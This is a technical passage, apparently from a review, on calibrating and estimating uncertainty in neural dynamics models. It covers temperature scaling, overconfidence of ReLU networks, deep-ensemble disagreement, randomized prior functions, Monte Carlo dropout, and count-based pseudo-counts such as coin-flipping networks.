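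These results come from photographs and medical scans, not from dynamics models. A designer can't tell from the architecture alone whether a state estimator is overconfident or underconfident, and has to compare its probabilities with measured states from the environment where the agent will use it.

### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying the softmax. At T = 1 nothing changes. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a lower one moves them further apart. For logits of (4, 0):

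| Temperature | Scaled logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (8, 0) | 0.9997 and 0.0003 |
| 1 | (4, 0) | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.88 and 0.12 |

The designer chooses T by minimising the log loss on a calibration set that the network did not see in training. Suppose a state estimator outputs logits of (4, 0) for 100 transitions in this set, and measurements show that the first state was correct for 88 of them. The log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency, 0.88, so the fitted temperature is about 2. Overfitting is unlikely because only one number is fitted to 100 examples.

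Mattei and Loureiro proved that raising the temperature increases the entropy of a classifier's output unless the classes are already tied, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class. More flexible methods can make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100. A method with a full matrix of adjustable weights raised the error to 25.5%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%.

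| Network | Data | Error before scaling | Error after scaling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | Hekler and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |

The two groups binned their predictions differently, so the table is more reliable for before-and-after comparisons than for comparisons between the two groups' networks.

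Temperature scaling can fail when the calibration set is small. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the set, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted classifier puts all its probability on one class for every input. An estimator that is right 95% of the time has more than a one in three chance of making no mistakes on 20 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, but this also rules out correcting an underconfident model. A larger calibration set makes the problem less likely, but it costs more if the agent has to pay for measurements.

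The fitted temperature is also specific to the conditions in which the designer collected the calibration data. Hekler and colleagues applied temperature scaling to EVA and then tested it on corrupted images. At the two most severe levels of corruption, scaling raised the calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. This partly offsets the error in an underconfident model, but temperature scaling had already removed EVA's underconfidence.

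Even the best temperature doesn't change how two-class estimates rank by confidence. The higher of the two probabilities is 1/(1 + e^(−|g|/T)), which increases with the size of the gap g at every temperature T. In cases A and C the gap is zero, so both get 0.5 at every temperature.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by their highest probability, although *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), on questions about audio and video, describes it as preserving the ranking in general. Kuboyama's two images had highest probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, which become 0.70 and 0.75 at T = 0.5, so their order reverses. In practice such reversals seem to matter little. Rabanser and Papernot studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold (*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, 2025). Temperature scaling improved calibration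 but not the ranking, and only methods that used more information about the input improved the ranking substantially.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network gives one class a probability close to 1 if the input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

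The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and that each logit is a linear function of the input within a region. An input that moves outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear function, which the paper describes as hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, one logit outgrows all the others in almost every direction. The gaps between that logit and the others grow without limit, so the highest probability approaches 1.

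Suppose the gap between two logits grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance from the data. The gap is 4 at a distance of 40, which gives a confidence of 0.98, and 10 at a distance of 100, which gives 0.99995. There are no observations near either point to support these confidences. With temperature scaling at T = 2, the confidence still reaches 0.98, but at a distance of 80. A threshold on the highest probability would accept all of these inputs.

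This behaviour isn't inevitable. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that fade to zero with distance from the training points. Far from the data, the logits are close to zero, so the probabilities approach 1/K for each of the K classes. They also proposed training ReLU networks to give uniform probabilities on noise images and on the nearby images they classify most confidently. This reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated data sets, with little change in accuracy on the original task.

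The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values have fixed limits, so it doesn't apply directly to images, though Hein and colleagues still constructed noise images that their ordinary networks classified with high confidence. It applies more directly to a dynamics model that takes an unbounded quantity such as speed or distance as input. Even with bounded inputs, the log loss doesn't constrain the output where there is no data, so low confidence there would come from luck or the network's design.

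### How well does the highest probability rank errors?

An agent that only has to decide which estimates to trust first needs confidence scores that rank them well, even if the scores aren't calibrated. Ranking quality is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 50% for an uninformative score and 100% for a perfect one.

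In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested the highest class probability as a confidence signal on three sets of images, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes).

| Data | Test error | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
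| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

The wrong predictions had high average confidence, but the correct ones usually had higher confidence still, so confidence was useful for ranking predictions even though its raw value was misleading. The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet this score still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%. Confidence was much worse at detecting unfamiliar data that resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC for detecting words from blogs was only 61%.

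The good ranking has a theoretical reason. *Knowing When to Answer* proves that the highest class probability is the best possible score for choosing which predictions to accept if, for every input, it equals the chance that the prediction is correct. This is because an agent that accepts a fixed number of estimates makes the fewest mistakes by accepting those most likely to be correct. Calibration that holds only on average doesn't guarantee this result.

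More elaborate methods have often failed to beat a classifier's highest class probability as a confidence score. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores from several research fields on familiar images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No other method beat the highest probability across this range. Sometimes the plain score came first, and sometimes its average over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off did. Specialised methods did better mainly on new classes, especially those very different from the training data.

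Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding error that makes the score look worse than it is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, any probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, that happens once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17, so gaps of 20 and 40 give the same probability. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 86% to 95%.

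Some classifiers still rank their errors poorly, but simple adjustments can often fix the ranking. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tested more than 20 adjustable scores computed from the logits on 84 ImageNet classifiers. After tuning, classifiers with similar accuracy ranked their errors about equally well, including some that had done so very poorly before. The classifiers that gained most from tuning tended to be underconfident, which may make the method relevant to architectures like ConvNeXt.

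A more computationally intensive approach is to alter the input slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score based on six mild changes, such as a small rotation or some blur. In every family of models, this score ranked errors on unaltered test images less well than the highest probability did. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 5.7 percentage points lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Their explanation is that a small change can flip the prediction only if the top two logits are already close, and the original output already shows whether they are. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the shift in the logits barely predicted errors (AUROC 51.5%).

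The approach did help where something had corrupted the confidence itself. Kalita and Singh tested images with tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. The consistency score separated these from ordinary images with an AUROC of 83%. The highest probability gave 37%, worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to receive higher confidence than the ordinary ones. On photographs with added noise, consistency also did better than the gap between the logits, but the gain didn't extend to kinds of corruption missing from the data used to fit the combined score.

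The main weakness of using the highest class probability as a confidence score is still that wrong predictions can score high. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that this score is a single number from the end of the network, so an unusual input and a typical one can receive the same score even when their internal features differ. Adding a measure of how typical the features are for the predicted class helped catch such errors, especially where the highest probability alone had ranked errors poorly. Adding measures of how well the features separate the classes helped little because the highest probability already contained that information.

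## What does disagreement within an ensemble measure?

A single classifier can give the same probability after two tries as after two hundred, but the members of an ensemble may disagree where the data don't settle the answer. Researchers have long combined models to make better predictions. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) used ensembles to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks, and its method became standard.

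### Building a deep ensemble

The designer chooses a network that outputs a probability distribution and a loss, such as the log loss, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The designer then trains several copies independently, five by default, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the full training set. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Training can also include slightly altered inputs, which makes the predictions smoother.

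Starting weights matter because the loss of a neural network has many minima. Members that start in different places can end in different minima, which fit the training data about equally well but may give different predictions elsewhere. In a tabular classifier, the log loss for each row has a single minimum, so with enough training the members agree in cases A and B. In case C, they differ only as much as their starting values did.

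Bootstrapping also makes the members differ. Each member trains on its own sample of n examples, drawn with replacement from the n in the data set. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this loss of data made their networks worse. They recommend bootstrapping mainly for models whose training is not already random.

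Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much the training data and the random seed each contribute to disagreement. They randomly reweighted the data many times and trained a whole ensemble on each version. On several classification tasks, the seed accounted for the larger part of the disagreement. An ordinary deep ensemble captures only that part. They also proved that the combined estimate approaches the Bayesian value, which falls in proportion to 1/n, if the model family contains the truth and some technical conditions hold. The proof applies to large samples, so it does not cover an action with two tries.

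### Separating doubt from disagreement

When the members predict a number, each can output a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The variance of the combined prediction is then

total variance = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ.

An ensemble's total variance is the average of its members' own variances, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members predict where a sliding cart will stop, each with a variance of 4 cm². If their means are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 cm, the variance of the means is 0.4 cm² and the total is 4.4 cm². If the means are 6, 6, 10, 14 and 14 cm, their average is still 10 cm, but their variance is 12.8 cm² and the total is 16.8 cm². If the members output only a mean, the aleatoric term is missing. On a small test problem, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread of such members'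 predictions was a worse guide to uncertainty than the total variance from members that also learned a variance.

For classes, the usual split is based on entropy. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If p̄ is the average of the members' distributions pₘ, then

H(p̄) = average of the H(pₘ) + I.

The remainder I is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. It measures how much, on average, learning which member is right would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, and it is never negative. The table applies the formula to five members that predict whether the agent will move one square or slide two.

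| Members' probabilities of a single move | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

In the second row, each member at 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the member at 0.5 has 1 bit, so the average is 0.58 bits. The average prediction is the same as in the first row, but five predictions of 0.5 suggest that the ice really is random, as in case A, while split predictions suggest that more tries would show which members are right.

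Variance can also measure disagreement over class probabilities. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which concerns El Niño forecasts, adds up the variance of each class's probability across the members. For the split ensemble this gives 0.128 + 0.128 = 0.256, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two classes. The sum equals the members' average Brier score minus the Brier score of their averaged prediction. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened. Whichever way the agent moves, the five members have an average Brier score of 0.756 and their averaged prediction has a score of 0.500, a difference of 0.256.

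Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging the members reduces squared error, not how much error remains in the average. The members' average squared error can't be smaller than their variance, so wide disagreement proves that some of them are wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right, because if all five members make the same mistake, disagreement is zero and averaging gains nothing.

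### The noise in a five-member spread

Five members are a small sample of the networks that training could have produced. Suppose that if we retrained endlessly, the predictions for some state would roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. A finite ensemble's estimate of that standard deviation would then fall in the following range 95% of the time.

| Members | Range of the estimated standard deviation |
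|---|---|
| 5 | 0.035 to 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.055 to 0.145 |
| 20 | 0.068 to 0.131 |

In these figures, the sum of squares is divided by M − 1, where M is the number of members. The usual formula for a mixture divides by M, which makes the variance of five members a fifth too small on average.

The noise can reverse the ranking of two states. If one state has twice the true spread of the other, independent five-member estimates rank them in the wrong order about one time in ten, and ten-member estimates do so about one time in 40.

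A small ensemble can also miss a minority prediction. If 20% of all possible trained networks would predict a slide, the chance that none of five members does so is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that ensembles usually have only five to ten members because each takes a lot of computation to train, and that this harms the epistemic part of the estimate most. The mutual information also can't exceed log₂ M for an ensemble of M members, which is 2.3 bits for five members, although complete uncertainty over 64 squares would be 6 bits.

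### Agreement without evidence

Bootstrapping fails badly in case B, where the agent has moved one square on both of its tries. Every resample of two identical results is the same, so every member assigns probability 1 to moving one square. The spread is therefore zero after only two tries, however many members the ensemble has. The table compares the spread of a large bootstrapped ensemble of count tables with the standard deviation of the Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior.

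| Measured results | Posterior standard deviation | Bootstrap spread |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 single moves, 100 slides | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 1 single move, 1 slide | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| B: 2 single moves | 0.19 | 0 |
| C: none | 0.29 | no data to resample |

The two methods agree when there are 200 mixed results. With only two results, the bootstrap gives no spread if they match and too much if they differ.

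Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified the general problem that bootstrapping has no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data. If an agent has never received a reward, every resampled data set contains only zero rewards, so all the ensemble members may predict zero reward everywhere, and the agent then has no reason to explore further. Random starting weights make neural networks in an ensemble differ somewhat, but the amount of variation is a by-product of training and needn't match how little the agent knows.

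Their remedy gives each member k a second network, pₖ, with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum

fₖ(x) + pₖ(x),

and training adjusts only fₖ so that the sum fits the data. Where there are data, each fₖ learns to cancel out its own pₖ, and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing forces the cancellation, and the different random functions keep the members apart.

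In a simple case the method is exact. Suppose the agent is estimating a single number, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, from n measurements with noise of variance 1. Each member draws a value u from the prior and adds fresh noise, also of variance 1, to every measurement. It then fits the sum to the noisy measurements, with a penalty on the trainable part. The result is

(sum of the noisy measurements + u) / (n + 1).

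The numerator contains n + 1 independent random terms, each with a variance of 1, so the variance across members is (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1). This is the Bayesian posterior variance. The standard deviation is 1 without data, 0.58 after two measurements and 0.07 after 200. Two identical measurements no longer remove the spread, because each member has its own noise and its own u.

Osband and colleagues proved this for all linear models with normal noise, but relied on experiments for deep networks. In one experiment, the agent had to make the same penalized move up to 60 times in a row to reach the only reward. The number of attempts that random exploration needs on this task doubles with every extra step. Of three bootstrapped ensembles of 20 networks, only the one with added random functions succeeded on the long versions. On another task, where the agent had to swing a pole upright,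 this method was the only one tested that earned any positive reward.

Those ensembles predicted returns, not states, so their results are indirect evidence about state estimators. The designer must also choose the size of the random functions, which largely determines the spread where there are no data, as the α's of a Dirichlet prior do.

### Errors that all members share

Random functions can't help when every member ignores the same information. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three dynamics models for a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. All three used the same fixed image encoder. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing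 the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak altered the models' inputs and traced the failure to all three models relying on the pusher's own velocity and ignoring how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which is where a change in friction shows up. They therefore don't expect a more varied ensemble to solve the problem. The gap between the predicted image features and those of the next real image did double on the slippery floor, but an agent can compute that gap only after taking the measurement.

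This can happen even without a shared encoder. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks for data made up of linked points, such as road sensors, had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Even on shifted data, where errors grew, the ensemble improved the log loss by less than 3%. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Disagreement therefore doesn't directly measure whether an input is new.

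Deep ensembles nevertheless have a strong record on benchmarks. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls them the de facto gold standard because they have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. According to the review, their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. An ensemble can also perform well on average across benchmarks and still fail completely on a particular kind of change, such as a slippery floor.

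### Conflict or ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues object to the entropy formula itself. A learner with no information about the ice, as in case C, treats every probability of a single move as equally plausible. The formula assigns it 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, even though it has no data. The maximum epistemic uncertainty, 1 bit, goes to a learner with more information, which has established that the ice is deterministic but not which outcome it produces. They conclude that mutual information, the formula's epistemic term, measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

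The same amount of spread can also give different disagreement scores. Two members that predict probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have a disagreement of 0.007 bits, while two that predict 0.90 and 1.00 have 0.052 bits, seven times as much.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends the measure as capturing how much new data could reduce the prediction's uncertainty. On this view, the deterministic ice should score high because one try would resolve the uncertainty, whereas a learner with no idea of the probability would still be unsure after one try. Jain and Bates give a similar reason for the higher score near 0 and 1, where the outcome is nearly certain and more data could remove most of the remaining doubt. An agent deciding whether to gather data can use such a measure, provided it doesn't treat a low value as proof of knowledge.

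Using ensemble disagreement to choose which data to label next has given mixed results. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) tested this on images in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. On handwritten digits, choosing by mutual information, which measures disagreement, worked as well as choosing by total entropy. On pictures of clothing it worked less well, and for much of the run no better than choosing at random. The experiments also cast doubt on disagreement as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, since a disagreement measure came first on only one of 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. But disagreement did better than total entropy at spotting moderately corrupted versions of familiar images.

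### Proposed replacements

The same group had earlier proposed a different measure of disagreement. In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) argue that mutual information compares each member with the average prediction, as if the average were the truth. In the split ensemble that average is 0.5, although four of the five members predict something else. They instead compare every member with every other member, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how badly the distribution q describes outcomes drawn from p. For the split ensemble, the average over all pairs is 1.01 bits instead of 0.42. The measure has no upper limit, and it is infinite if one member gives zero probability to an outcome that another gives a nonzero probability.

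The ImageNet tests used unfamiliar classes and photographs that tend to fool classifiers. For ensembles that varied only the last layer, which take less compute than ensembles of complete networks, the new measure raised the AUROC from 56% to 61% on the unfamiliar classes and from 69% to 81% on the misleading photographs. For ensembles of complete networks, it made no real difference on the first test (both 72%) and was slightly worse on the second (88% against 89%).

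Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, combine confidence and disagreement in one score. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two highest average probabilities, and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations across members. The uncertainty score is

1 − μ₁ × [1 − exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁ + σ₂))].

With average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, standard deviations of 0.05 give a score of 0.20, and standard deviations of 0.3 give 0.49. The score therefore reduces trust in a confident average when the members disagree. But it can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The score is 1 whenever the two highest averages are equal, so five members at 0.5 get the same score as the split ensemble. The score may be enough to decide whether to trust an estimate, but not to decide whether more data would improve it.

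Their other measures apply a similar correction to each class before calculating entropies. In one test on 10,000 photographs, the new and old measures picked out mostly the same 1,500 or so photographs as the most uncertain. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) instead measures uncertainty separately for each class. None of these replacements can detect an error that all the members share, because each is calculated from those members' predictions.

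### Do the two parts measure different things?

If the entropy formula separated two kinds of uncertainty, one part should often be high while the other is low. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), using twelve methods, including deep ensembles. For every method, ranking the images by either part gave a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

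The formula helps to explain the result because its two parts add up to the entropy of the average prediction. If that prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, the total is 0.08 bits, and neither part can exceed that. In a data set with many easy images, both parts are therefore close to zero for the same images.

The aleatoric part also includes uncertainty due to missing knowledge, as it did in case C under the uniform prior. When Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on growing shares of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the aleatoric estimate started high and then fell, although the photographs had not become any clearer.

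The strength of this overlap varies. In the 2024 experiments of Schweighofer and colleagues, many of the measures correlated strongly on familiar images but only weakly on unfamiliar ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and the distance of an image's internal features from those of the training data. Combining different methods may separate the two kinds of uncertainty better than splitting the output of one ensemble.

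### Disagreement in large networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks disagreed less, even though more parameters give a network more ways to fit the same data. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks, varying the width of the networks and the amount of training data. On handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on little data, where they had expected it to peak. For those ensembles, disagreement was worse than chance at distinguishing photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, from familiar images.

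Kirsch suggests that a wide network already acts as an ensemble inside. Averaging m independent predictions divides their standard deviation by √m. If the predictions of separate networks have a standard deviation of 0.20, averages over 16 networks have a standard deviation of 0.05. An ensemble of such averages therefore shows little disagreement, even though the individual predictions vary as much as before. Kirsch confirmed the effect by grouping 24 image classifiers into increasingly large sub-ensembles.

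The same thing may happen inside a single wide network, but this is still a hypothesis. Kirsch found some support for it by extracting ten sub-networks from one wide digit classifier, which recovered most of the disagreement of a full ensemble. But the sub-networks' combined entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy. Long training can have a similar effect to width. Gillis and colleagues gave one network 100 output layers, and in some experiments these converged on almost the same predictions.

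Lower disagreement doesn't always make the ranking worse. In Kirsch's digit experiments, wider networks disagreed less on all images but separated familiar from unfamiliar ones slightly better. A disagreement threshold that suits one network size may therefore be useless for another, even if the ranking is still good.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting, and normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching during prediction, runs the same input through the network perhaps 10 to 30 times, and treats the outputs as the members of an ensemble. The entropy and variance formulas then apply unchanged.

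Monte Carlo dropout was introduced as approximate Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues think it is more plausibly an ensemble whose members share weights, because a Bayesian posterior must depend on the data, whereas the dropout rate is often fixed in advance. Fellaji and Pennerath found that disagreement shrinks in large networks with this method too.

Osband and colleagues proved that dropout has a more basic limitation. Copying every example in the data set leaves the dropout spread unchanged, because training minimises the average loss and the copies don't change that average. One single move and one slide therefore give the same spread as the 100 of each in case A, although case A provides much stronger evidence. Later versions tune the dropout rate to the data, which improves the approximation but doesn't guarantee how quickly the spread shrinks.

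The same argument applies to a deep ensemble that trains on randomly drawn examples for a fixed number of steps, since duplicating the data doesn't change the distribution of examples each member trains on. With bootstrapping, however, the spread is ten times smaller in case A.

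## Can a neural network supply the equivalent of a count?

For a tabular estimator, an exact formula relates ensemble disagreement to the visit count. The formula shows how to train a network whose output behaves like a count, even when the agent never sees the same state twice.

### From spread to count

Suppose an agent has measured n tries of an action, and a share p̂ of them moved it one square. Each member of a large bootstrapped ensemble averages n results resampled from those n. A single draw is 1 with probability p̂ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p̂(1 − p̂). Averaging n independent draws divides this by n:

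variance across members = p̂(1 − p̂) / n.

The spread therefore depends on both the count and the randomness of the outcome. An action that gave 81 single moves in 90 tries has a variance of 0.09/90 = 0.001, and so does one that gave 125 in 250. If the results are mixed, the agent can recover the count by dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by the variance. In case B, where both tries moved the agent one square, this gives 0/0. The recovered count is also very noisy when the ensemble is small. With five members and a true count of 200, it falls between about 70 and 1,650 in 95% of cases.

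In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a similar ratio to decide which past transitions an agent should train on again. They divide an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty about the return by its aleatoric uncertainty and take a logarithm. They reason that if an agent is equally unsure about the averages of two quantities, a new sample of the less noisy one is more informative. On 57 Atari games, agents that used this ratio outperformed agents that chose transitions by the size of their prediction error.

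The noise term disappears entirely if the outcome is replaced by a coin flip. This is the idea of Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Each visit to a state receives a random label of +1 or −1, whatever actually happened there. If z is the average of the n labels c₁, …, cₙ, then

E[z²] = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[cᵢcⱼ] = (1/n²) × n = 1/n.

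The square of any label is 1, which contributes the n. Labels from different visits are independent, so their products average zero.

One coin gives a poor estimate. After two visits, for example, z² is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Lobel and colleagues therefore flip 20 coins per visit and average the 20 values of z². For a true count of 200, the estimated count falls between about 117 and 417 in 95% of cases. This estimate is imprecise but easily good enough to tell case A from case B.

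### Sharing counts between similar states

A linear model can share counts between states. Describe each action in each state by a list of features φ, and let Φ be the matrix with one row of features for each past measurement. In Bayesian linear regression, with noise of variance σ² and a normal prior of variance σ²/λ on each weight, the posterior variance of the prediction is

σ² φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ.

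A table corresponds to one-hot features, which are 1 in the position for one action in one state and 0 everywhere else. ΦᵀΦ is then a diagonal matrix of visit counts, and the expression reduces to σ²/(n + λ), where n is the count for that action in that state and λ acts like a number of imaginary measurements. The formula contains the inputs of past measurements but not their results, so two identical outcomes can't make the variance collapse as they do with bootstrapping.

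With other features, a measurement of one action also counts towards similar ones. Take σ² = λ = 1 and suppose the agent has tried an action with features (1, 0) 200 times. For an untried action with features (0.96, 0.28), the variance is

0.96²/201 + 0.28²/1 = 0.083.

In a table, an action would reach this variance after 11 tries, so 200 tries of the first action reduce the variance for the second as much as 11 tries of the second would. More tries of the first action could never raise this equivalent count above about 12, because they don't reduce the second term.

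The shared count is reliable only if the features distinguish squares that behave differently. If two squares have identical features but only one is slippery, 200 tries on the firm square also give the slippery one an apparent count of 200.

Lobel and colleagues proved that a linear model trained on coin flips has an expected squared output of φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ. This is the formula for Bayesian variance with σ² = 1 and λ = 0, so both quantities depend on counts in the same way. A neural network learns its own features, so its training determines which states share counts.

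### Density-model pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts in 2016, using a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible observation. The pseudo-count comes from how much that probability rises when the model trains on the observation once more. Call the probability ρ before this update and ρ′ after it. If the model behaved like a table with N visits to this state out of n in total, then

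ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

Eliminating n gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For a state that accounts for 3 of 100 visits, ρ is 0.03 and ρ′ is 4/101, and the formula returns 3. With a model of images, the formula still returns a number, although no exact count exists. An image that the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count well above zero if training on similar images has raised its probability.

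According to Lobel and colleagues, the density model must output properly normalised probabilities, assign a higher probability to an observation whenever it trains on that observation, and update exactly once per visit. The last two conditions matter because the formula gives a negative pseudo-count if the probability falls after an update, and roughly half the pseudo-count if a higher learning rate doubles the rise, even though the agent has visited the state just as often. The three conditions rule out many powerful models and common techniques such as training in batches.

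### Coin-flipping networks

A coin-flipping network avoids these conditions by turning counting into a regression problem. Each time the agent visits a state, it stores the state with a new list of 20 coin flips. The network learns to predict the flips from the state by minimizing squared error. A state visited several times has several conflicting lists, so the prediction with the lowest error is their average. The mean of the squared outputs estimates 1/n, where n is the number of visits, and its square root gives the exploration bonus 1/√n.

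The method could assign a very high count to an unfamiliar state, because the network's outputs tend to be close to zero for inputs very unlike its training data, and an output of zero corresponds to an infinite count. Lobel and colleagues prevent this by adding a fixed random network, as in the randomised priors of Osband and colleagues. They scale it so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. They also train more often on recently added states and on those with low estimated counts.

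The coin-flipping network's estimates closely followed the true visit counts after 100,000 steps on pictures of a 42 × 42 grid. Pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, a density model for images, gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. The coin-flipping network was also more accurate on pictures of the Taxi problem, in which a random agent reached about 6,500 different states in the larger version.

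When Lobel and colleagues removed the random network and the extra training on rare states, the estimates were still accurate for states visited more than five times, but not for those visited less often. When they kept both additions but replaced every coin flip with zero, states visited more than once got almost no bonus. So the random network identifies new states, and the coin flips let the method estimate how many times a state has been visited.

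The method needs some changes before it can serve as a confidence signal for a dynamics model. It counts visits to each state but not how often the agent tried each action there, so a square could have a high count even if the agent has never tried moving right from it. Lobel and colleagues leave adding actions to future work. They also tested accuracy only on states the agent had visited, so their results don't show whether the network gives sensible counts to unvisited states.

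Storing visits also takes memory. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues stored up to 20 million visits and reserved 160 GB of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments. If old visits are discarded, familiar states look new again. This error is fairly safe for an agent deciding whether to trust an estimate, but it leads to unnecessary measurements.

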